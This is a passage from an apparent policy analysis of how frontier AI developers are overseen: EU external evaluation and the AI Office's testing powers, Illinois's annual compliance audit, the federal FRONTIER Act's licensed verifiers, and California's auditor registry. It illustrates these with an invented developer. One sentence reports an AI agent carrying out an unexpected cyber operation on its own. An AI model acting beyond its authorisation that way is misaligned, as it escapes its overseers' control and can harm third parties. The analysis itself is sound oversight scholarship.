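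A provider that has not signed the code of practice must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a provider compare its measures with the code's and explain the gaps. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information.

It is unclear whether such a provider could do without outside evaluators altogether. It could argue that Article 55 does not mention them and that recital 114 accepts internal testing. The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires evaluation to reflect the state of the art, and that most of the industry has agreed to a code that includes external testing. The provider's case would be stronger if it could show that its own evaluators were independent of the team launching the model.

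Meta may be the first to test this. Foo (2025) reported in *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* that Meta had refused to sign the code. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed.

### From the first draft to the final text

The AI Office published the first draft of the code of practice on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The draft already called for assessment by independent experts, but only in general terms, and much of it consisted of open questions. The second draft, which followed on 19 December, was twice as long and much more detailed, according to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*.

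The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, criticized the second draft on the day it appeared. CCIA's *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) complained that the drafters had revived mandatory third-party assessment, which legislators had rejected while negotiating the Act. If so, the association had a serious point about democratic process, because unelected experts were reversing a decision made by elected legislators. But the code is voluntary, and a company that objects can refuse to sign and instead defend its own methods.

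*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a two-page paper with no named author, makes a more detailed objection. It came from Microsoft, whose German subsidiary sent it to the economy ministry in Berlin on 10 February 2025, according to Germany's public register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2026).

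Under the second draft of the code, providers were expected to give external evaluators, on request, "non-restrictive" access to the model and enough time, engineering support and computing power. Microsoft argued that this went far beyond normal practice, in which companies gave selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules. The company also wanted the code to recognise other kinds of outside scrutiny after release, such as independent research and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws).

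Bug bounties are a poor substitute for giving evaluators unrestricted access to a powerful model, because they usually begin after customers have the product and participants normally work with the safeguards on. Unrestricted access does create security risks, especially if the evaluator receives a version without safeguards.

The drafters presented the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) in March and took comments until the end of the month. The draft included external assessment before and after a model's release. On 8 April, Microsoft sent the ministry a second paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which asked the drafters to make external assessment optional. The paper relied on recital 114 and argued that the science of evaluation was young, that few outsiders were qualified, and that compulsory external tests would use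 up limited safety resources without a clear benefit.

The shortage of evaluators was a real problem. The immaturity of the science is a weaker argument for internal testing, because a company's own staff use the same unreliable methods, and an outside team may at least make different mistakes.

Microsoft proposed that the code encourage, rather than require, external assessment before release, and only under three conditions: the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, the provider lacked the expertise to assess those risks, and it could find qualified assessors. The final text kept the requirement, but its two exemptions resemble the first and third conditions. It has no exemption for companies with strong internal teams; such an exemption would have excused most of the largest developers.

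The wording on access also became more cautious. Evaluators now receive "adequate" access, with the more intrusive kinds provided "as appropriate", and signatories must consider the security risks. The guideline of 20 business days, however, gives evaluators a specific length of time to ask for.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused large technology companies of lobbying to weaken the EU's code of practice for AI models and of having structural advantages in the drafting process, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*. The companies did not get their main demand on external evaluation. Microsoft signed the code anyway, according to MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models*.

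### The AI Office as a tester

The EU can also test a model itself. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check a provider's compliance if the documents it has requested are not enough. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can fine a provider that refuses access.

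The AI Office has no duty to test any model, and providers do not need its approval to release one. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a sequence of three powers in which the Office can request information, then evaluate a model, then demand changes, which can include restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market.

The European Commission set out the practical rules in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission decides what access it needs and sets a deadline. It can ask for the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, up to everything the provider's own employees can see. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider cannot watch the tests.

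An expert appointed by the Commission is in a stronger position than an evaluator under the code, who depends on the signatory's view of what is adequate. The rules on independence are also stricter. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with a provider, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. Providers can object to the Commission's choice of expert. Many specialist evaluators have worked under contract for AI developers, so the Commission may have few experts to choose from.

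The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, far above the Californian maximum. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market on initial evidence of a violation, before it opens formal proceedings.

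*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) points out that these powers arrived days after the first reported case of an AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation on its own. Such an incident could give the AI Office grounds for an evaluation under Article 92.

The AI Office began more gently, with "technical compliance dialogues", held since 2025, in which it discusses providers' risk assessments with them and presses for improvements. The European Commission called these talks its first tool of choice and planned to continue them after August. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and reported that the 60-member scientific panel had held its first meeting.

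The Commission's investigation of Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, falls under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, rather than the AI Act. The Commission opened the case in January 2026 after manipulated sexual images appeared on X, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

How often the AI Office tests models will depend partly on its staff. When the code appeared, its drafters called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had assumed when writing the code that only 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk rules, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. They also urged the Commission to copy Britain's AISI, which recruits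 through its own headhunters and pays technical staff well above normal government rates. The 2026 amendments require the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but leave the amount to the normal budget process.

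## Illinois: a yearly outside audit of the developer's compliance

Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first American state to require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts in 2028. The auditor will check the company's compliance, whereas outside evaluators under the EU's code of practice test the model.

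Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows California and New York law, including the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. The Act sets the same 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as New York and, like California, protects whistleblowers. Its main addition is the audit in section 10(d).

### Which companies, and which duties

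The audit requirement applies only to large frontier developers, using the other two states' thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in yearly revenue. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to follow a framework and to hire an auditor begin a year later. A company that first qualifies as large after that has 90 days before its audit duty starts.

The Act sets no deadline for completing the audit, so the first public report may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers consider a trial audit before audits become mandatory.

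The auditor checks compliance with "this Section", meaning section 10, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, false statements and redactions, and the duty to send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. The duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit need not cover them. An auditor would look at incidents only indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them. Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, which is broader than the text.

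### Choosing the auditor

The developer chooses and pays its own auditor. No state body licenses auditors or approves the choice, but the Act does set some conditions.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. If a developer hired a clearly unqualified firm, the attorney general could argue that the developer had not obtained the audit the law requires.

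Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, so an auditor cannot own shares in the developer. But the Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether a firm could audit a developer that also pays it large consulting fees. The auditor must describe in its report how it manages conflicts of interest and disclose any that its staff have.

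The developer may not make the auditor's payment, or its amount, depend on the audit's result. It can still replace an auditor who finds too many problems, and auditors paid by the companies they check have a poor record in some other industries. The Act does not require a developer to change auditors periodically or prevent it from changing them every year.

### What the auditor may see

The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. These materials would presumably also include test logs, internal reports and records of decisions, because the auditor could not otherwise tell whether the developer had followed its framework.

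The Act doesn't specify whether "materials" include the model itself. An auditor might argue that it needs to rerun a test to confirm a reported score, and the developer might reply that the logs are enough. The Act doesn't name anyone to settle such a dispute. The auditor's best leverage is probably its report, which must describe the information the auditor reviewed and so could reveal what the developer withheld.

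Developers may also impose security protocols that make auditors read documents on company premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and require confidentiality. These precautions make sense for a file that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards. If developers applied them to the minutes of every meeting, the audit would be slower and leave less evidence for anyone checking the auditor's work later.

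### The report and its readers

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10. It must describe and explain any material deviations, and give any recommendations for improving compliance. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has put senior people in charge and given them enough power. The report must describe the audit's methods and list the people who worked on the audit, and the lead auditor must sign it.

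The audit report goes first to the developer. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to both the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years.

The developer may redact the audit report on much the same grounds as in California, such as trade secrets and security, and must justify each redaction. The auditor can check redactions in the framework and the transparency reports, because the redaction rules are part of section 10. But the developer redacts the audit report after the auditor has signed it, so the next year's auditor may be the first outsider able to check those redactions.

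State officials have no express right to the full report. The first version of the audit clause, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of 11 May, allowed them to see the report on request with only the redactions that federal law required. Eight days later, a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) made their access subject to the developer's ordinary redactions and tightened the rules on auditors.

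| | Draft of 11 May | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Audits begin | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditor's qualifications | None listed | Demonstrated competence, including experience of working with frontier safety experts |
| Financial ties | No rule | No financial interest on either side; pay may not depend on the result |
| Failures the auditor reports | Any it identifies | Material deviations |
| Security protocols | Not mentioned | Developer may impose them |
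| Report available to the state on request | Redacted only as federal law requires | Redacted on the same grounds as published documents |

According to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026), the later amendments responded to concerns from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency, Anthropic and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation.

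Officials may still obtain an unredacted report in some cases. The Act exempts any such reports the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently thought the state might have some. A developer could hand one over voluntarily, and the attorney general could presumably demand one in a lawsuit.

An unfavorable audit report does not stop the developer from releasing a model and is not itself a violation of the Act. The developer is liable for the underlying failures, such as breaking its own framework or publishing a false statement, and for failing to have the audit done. The maximum penalties match New York's, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue for them.

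The Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor. It also does not require an auditor who discovers a serious danger to warn the state, and the developer's confidentiality terms might prevent a voluntary warning.

### A clean audit of a lenient threshold

Like California's law, section 10 leaves the developer to choose its own danger thresholds and prescribes no test of the model.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, writes a framework for hacking risk. It promises to give each new model ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company's network, and to offer the model only to customers it has vetted if the model succeeds at least nine times. The next model succeeds six times, and Larkfield releases it to everyone.

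The auditor finds logs of all ten attempts, dated before the release. She counts the successes again and confirms that Larkfield tested the same version it released. The executives named in the framework reviewed the result, and the transparency report described it accurately. She concludes that Larkfield has substantially complied, and Larkfield publishes her report on its website.

Larkfield's threshold was far too lenient, set as if an attacker would need the model to work almost every time. A criminal who can keep trying needs only one success. If the model has a 60 per cent chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent.

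The auditor could add a paragraph about this to her report, but the Act does not require one. The recommendations that the Act mentions concern Larkfield's compliance, and Larkfield has complied.

A vague framework is easier to follow. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes one company's commitment that "we may also solicit external expert input". An auditor cannot meaningfully check this commitment because the company keeps it whether or not it seeks any input. The centre wants developers to write more concrete frameworks and other states to set standards for what a framework must contain.

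### What such an audit can catch

The same auditor would be much more useful if Larkfield had been careless. Suppose the launch date is close and the safety team runs only four of the ten attempts. The model succeeds in three, and the team assumes it would have succeeded in fewer than nine of the ten. Larkfield reports that the model did not reach the threshold.

An outsider in California would probably learn of this only if an employee spoke up. The Illinois auditor would ask for ten logs and find four. She would have to report and explain the material deviation, and Larkfield would have to publish her report. Larkfield could not plausibly redact a skipped test as a trade secret. The attorney general could then sue Larkfield for failing to follow its own framework and perhaps for making a misleading statement.

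An auditor could also find that the developer had tested an earlier version of the model, then changed the model and released it without the further tests its framework required. Because the audit covers the ban on false statements, she can also compare the company's public statements with its staff's internal writing. If the first Larkfield, with its six successes, had announced that its model posed no serious hacking risk, she could have questioned that claim even though the company had followed its framework.

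The review of internal controls may reveal weaknesses before they lead to a violation. Perhaps Larkfield's head of safety has to approve every release but reports to the executive who sets the launch dates, and has never refused one. Even though Larkfield has broken no rule, the auditor can report that the person responsible for the framework lacks the power to enforce it.

An outside auditor can check a developer's compliance without determining how dangerous its model is. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called many of the bill's requirements modest relative to the scale of the technology, in a statement quoted in WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*.

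### Who wanted the audit

The amendment of 11 May replaced the whole text of SB 315, an older bill. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May. Members of both parties sponsored it.

SB 315 followed months of hearings and private negotiations. Moore (2026) reported in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* that Anthropic and OpenAI took part and had both hired lobbyists in the state capital. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's sponsor, first backed a stricter proposal that also covered the safety of children using chatbots. She switched to SB 315 after what she called "recommendations and red lines" emerged from the negotiations. Edly-Allen defended the audit by saying the state needed "outside reporting rather than reporting from within".

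Anthropic supported both proposals. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state government relations, said that enforceable accountability mattered more as models became more powerful, and that SB 315 would set a baseline for every leading developer, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want its rivals held to a framework, because it already publishes one.

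OpenAI's reasons had more to do with federal politics. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued that states could create a national standard in practice by passing matching laws. He considered independent audits essential to that standard, but he wanted the federal government to lead the testing of advanced models and warned states against "highly technical reviews" that federal experts could do better. The Illinois audit fits that position well because it gives the state no role in testing.

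Pritzker also presented the law as a substitute for federal action. The Daily Herald reported that he said at the signing that Congress and the president should have passed similar legislation but had been unwilling. The Trump administration had warned states to stand down and leave time for a national framework, according to Pluribus News' *Blue states push toward de facto national AI safety standard*.

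### Can anyone do the job?

Several technology trade groups opposed the bill, mainly because of the audit. NetChoice's *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315* (2026) asked the governor to veto the bill or at least strike section 10(d). NetChoice argued that nobody had written auditing standards for frontier AI safety or certified anyone to apply them, so companies would be fined for not doing something impossible. The Consumer Technology Association also warned of a shortage of qualified auditors and wanted Illinois to wait for results from other states. The head of the American Innovators Network told legislators that no American company was accredited to audit frontier models, according to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026).

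Some commentators outside the industry agreed. Bramwell (2026) was the bluntest, writing in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that does not exist.

The bill's supporters answered that the necessary skills already exist. Scott Weiser of the Secure AI Project pointed to small specialist evaluation firms and traditional auditors. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, said legislators had looked into the market and were comfortable keeping the audit requirement. The NYU centre added that developers and auditors had until 2028 to prepare, and that the law would encourage the profession to grow.

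The objection about standards has some force because, without agreed methods, two competent auditors could disagree on whether a company had "substantially complied", and a developer could look for the more lenient one. The NYU centre suggests that the state's emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. The lack of firms accredited to audit models matters less than it seems, because the Act requires an audit of the company rather than its models, and auditors can count test logs and check dates without a mature science of AI risk.

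CCIA, the trade association that had opposed outside assessment in the EU's code, asked Illinois to study the idea first, as Virginia was doing (CCIA 2026). But Virginia is studying whether private bodies should assess AI systems against standards for preventing injury and property damage. That is harder than auditing a developer's compliance, as Illinois requires, so doubts about Virginia's approach do not show that Illinois's audit is premature.

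Other objections concerned the wording. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, said that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) called the audit "theater" because no auditor could assess compliance with undefined terms. Some of the language NetChoice criticized, such as a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", is not in the Act, but other terms are, including "meaningful human oversight", which the Act does not define.

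NetChoice also warned that compliance costs would fall hardest on startups, though the audit requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. WIRED reported that Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google and Amazon, objected that companies would have to expose sensitive systems. The security protocols address much of that concern.

### When a federal audit can take its place

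Section 17 lets a developer comply with the Act by following federal rules. The state agency must list on its website any federal law, regulation or guidance document that qualifies. To qualify, the federal rules must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Act's, and their incident reporting requirements must be equivalent or stricter, though they need not require reports to Illinois.

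They must also require independent audits at least equivalent to those in Illinois, covering the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting. The incident reporting requirement goes further than Illinois, where the audit does not have to cover it.

A developer can choose to use a listed set of federal rules by declaring this to the agency. Illinois then treats the developer as complying with the Act to the extent that it meets those rules. If the developer breaks them, it violates the Act, so Illinois could hold a company to a federal guidance document that the federal government might not enforce.

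Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that California and New York have similar clauses but do not require the federal rules to include an audit. Section 17 of the Illinois Act applies to the whole Act, whereas the 11 May draft let federal rules replace only the section on incident reporting. So without the audit condition, a federal law that required only disclosure might have released developers from the Illinois audit.

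The voluntary government testing that President Trump set up in June would not qualify, because it does not require an independent audit. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, has a similar audit clause.

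## Licensed verifiers: the federal FRONTIER Act bill and California's auditor laws

The Illinois auditor can report that a developer kept its promises, but that law gives nobody the job of judging whether the promises were good enough. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create that job. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It combines a yearly compliance audit, much like the Illinois one, with an adequacy assessment of the biggest companies by a federally licensed IVO. California has also written rules for outside verifiers but does not require any developer to use one.

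### Two tiers of developer

The bill covers models above 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the state laws. It sorts their developers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI spending over 36 months | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
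| Outside checks | Yearly compliance audit | Yearly compliance audit, plus an IVO's assessment at least every six months |
| Who may do the work | A competent firm with no financial interest in the developer | For the assessment, an IVO with a federal licence |

A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test. Its affiliates' revenue and spending count too, so a laboratory inside a large technology company qualifies on the whole group's figures. The spending test would cover some young companies that spend heavily before they earn much, which the states' $500 million revenue test can miss. But the bill would not cover a laboratory that had spent $20 billion and sold almost nothing, because it would fail the revenue test.

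A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run the system. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if dangerous models became cheaper to train, Congress would have to amend the law to cover the companies building them.

The compliance audits would start a year after the bill became law. They would be narrower than the Illinois audit in one way, because the auditor would check only whether the developer followed its framework. But the auditor would have access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as documents, and the framework would have to meet minimum requirements set by the under secretary. Those requirements could rule out some of the vague promises that an Illinois auditor has to accept.

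Two clauses seem to conflict on whether officials would see the full audit report. One entitles them to a copy with the developer's redactions, but the other requires a developer that redacts any publication to send the under secretary the unredacted version.

### Getting a licence

An organisation that wanted to become an IVO would submit a plan to the under secretary. The plan would set out the organisation's benchmarks and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe corrections and check that developers made them, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The under secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. Expert panels could advise on the decision.

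The government would therefore approve methods proposed by private organisations, though it would also set minimum requirements for assessments. Each developer would choose its own IVO and presumably pay for it. The bill forbids developers from tying a compliance auditor's pay to the result, but it has no such rule for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to regulation.

The duty to hire an IVO begins up to a year after the under secretary first licenses an IVO with room for a client, so it would never begin if nobody qualified for a licence. The licensing regulations are due 180 days after the bill becomes law. If officials used all of that time, no company would have to hire an IVO for about a year and a half.

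### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, has grown very large. In its framework, it still promises to restrict a model only if the model succeeds in at least nine of ten simulated attacks on a company's network. The auditor in Illinois had to accept that threshold.

The IVO's staff read Larkfield's unredacted files, interview the safety team and look at the models Larkfield uses internally. Larkfield may impose only narrowly tailored security rules on them, and the IVO must describe any serious limit on its access in its report. The IVO concludes that the threshold is far too lenient, recommends a stricter one and asks Larkfield to offer its current model only to vetted customers.

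| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The IVO sends its report to the under secretary and Larkfield at the same time |
| By 15 March | Larkfield tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or will do, about the recommendations |
| Within 7 days of that answer | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| By 31 March | Larkfield sends the under secretary its framework, the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report |
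| By 1 September | The IVO submits its next report |

In Illinois, the developer receives the audit report first and redacts it before the state sees it. Under the federal bill, the under secretary would receive the IVO's findings when Larkfield does and could ask for the evidence behind them. Officials who thought the public version hid too much could have the under secretary review the redactions.

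The IVO could report more often than every six months if it thought the risks warranted it. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a finding or after a serious incident. If the IVO learned between reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to send a supplementary report. Larkfield would then have seven days to answer, and the IVO another seven to give its opinion.

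Suppose Larkfield answers that it will keep its threshold, and the IVO calls this inadequate. Larkfield could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing a deadline or misleading the under secretary, but ignoring a recommendation is not a listed violation. The under secretary's regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might include Larkfield's refusal. If they don't, Larkfield would mainly face bad publicity and a well-informed regulator.

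### From referral to emergency order

The bill has a stronger remedy for urgent cases. If an IVO decides that a model has inadequate safeguards and poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The secretary can also act without a referral, and against a frontier developer of any size.

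The secretary would begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip these steps if the danger left no time for them.

If the secretary served such an order on Larkfield on 1 April, Larkfield would have until 11 April to request an expedited hearing. The secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold the hearing and decide, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The order would lapse by 16 May at the latest, but before then the secretary could replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it after making a new finding.

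The order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, unless the secretary decided otherwise, so Larkfield could not avoid it by retraining the model under another name. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke the order could face up to ten years in prison. Larkfield could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington. Until the order became final, courts could hear only constitutional claims, so a company might have to withdraw its main product for up to 45 days on one official's preliminary judgement.

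The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised bans. But if the secretary were unwilling to act, nobody else in the federal government could do so on that ground.

The secretary's power to stop a release depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this requires only the risk to be present or impending, not the disaster itself, so it could cover a model on sale today that might help someone build a weapon next year. But a court might expect something closer to an emergency. An IVO could then call Larkfield's safeguards inadequate in report after report without giving the secretary grounds to stop a release.

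### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

An IVO has to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as safeguards good enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. One simple way to write the test is

B > p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

where B is the expected benefit, each p is the probability of a particular catastrophe, and each L is the loss it would cause.

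Suppose an assessor expects a model to bring $30 billion in benefits and estimates a 1 per cent chance of an attack that would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. At a 4 per cent chance, the expected loss is $40 billion and the model fails. No existing evaluation can reliably distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 4 per cent chance, so two careful assessors could reach opposite verdicts.

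The benefits are also hard to estimate. The developer knows the most about its product's likely uses, but has an incentive to be optimistic about them. The bill does not specify whether to count the developer's own profits, or whether to subtract benefits that customers could get from a rival's model. It also allows a more useful model to carry more risk, even if the people at risk get few of the benefits.

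The test also does not require every worthwhile safeguard. Suppose a filter that costs $1 million would cut the chance of the attack from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, reducing the expected loss by $5 billion. The model would pass without the filter, because its benefits already outweigh the risk. A better test would also require the developer to adopt every safeguard worth its cost.

A test that allowed no catastrophic risk would probably ban the most capable models, including some that people badly need. An assessor who weighs benefits must also consider how large a disaster could be, as well as how likely it is. Drug regulators make similar judgements using clinical trials that measure both benefits and harms, but AI assessors have nothing comparable for catastrophes.

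### Losing the licence

The bill would protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the licence would be the main penalty an IVO would face. The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO submitted a misleading plan, seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or broke its other duties. An IVO would also lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

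An IVO also loses its licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it shows that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the developer's failure to make them was to blame.

This gives IVOs a good reason not to be lenient, since one bad verdict could lose them every client. But someone has to discover the mistake, and because catastrophes are rare, a careless IVO might approve weak safeguards for years before anything went wrong. The under secretary's power to order a repeat assessment is the best protection against this, provided the office uses it. The rule may also encourage IVOs to recommend every correction they can think of, so that they can later point to the one that mattered.

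### The June draft and the bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much broader discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft covered subjects such as workforce development, AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also have given CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, a permanent basis in law, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains.

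The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still protect children, apply general laws and regulate companies that use AI. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing of frontier AI, praised the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. But the restriction on states would be permanent, while the broader one in the June draft would have lasted three years.

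The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on it since its referral to two House committees in July. Later that month, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

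### California's registry of auditors

Governor Newsom signed two laws on outside auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

A covered AI audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. If Larkfield hired a firm to check whether its procedures ensured it followed its framework, as SB 53 requires, the firm would have to register. A team hired to test whether Larkfield's model could break into a computer network probably would not, because it would be testing the model rather than the company's controls. An audit under the Illinois law probably would not be covered either, because the registration rules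 refer to California's laws.

To register, an auditor pays a fee, describes its services, names the California laws it audits under, and submits its operating procedure, including any standards it applies. The agency does not test the auditor's competence, and it must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

The rules on conduct are stricter. A registered auditor must have staff with the necessary skills and may not audit its own work. It may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible for the subject of the audit. Nobody may negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. The final law does not include an earlier version's ban on auditors working for a client for a year afterwards.

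The auditor's report must describe any problems, possible remedies, and important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. The auditor must keep its supporting documents for ten years. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants follow their own professional standards instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

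The law lets the state exclude dishonest auditors, but the registry may be expensive for such a small profession. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

### Designation without a duty

The other law, SB 813, creates a higher status for auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must write the criteria and application rules for designating IVOs, and procedures for suspending them or ending their designation. The agency must consider each applicant's technical staff, independence and handling of conflicts of interest, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An IVO may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but the fees may not depend on the result.

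The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and on any changes in its funding or governance that affect its independence. Designating an IVO does not mean that the state endorses any AI model the IVO has assessed.

Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, proposed the bill, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Early versions would have given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits (LegiPlex, *California Senate Bill SB813*). The June 2026 version would have created an AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law includes neither the lawsuit protection nor the commission, and gives the work to an existing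 agency.

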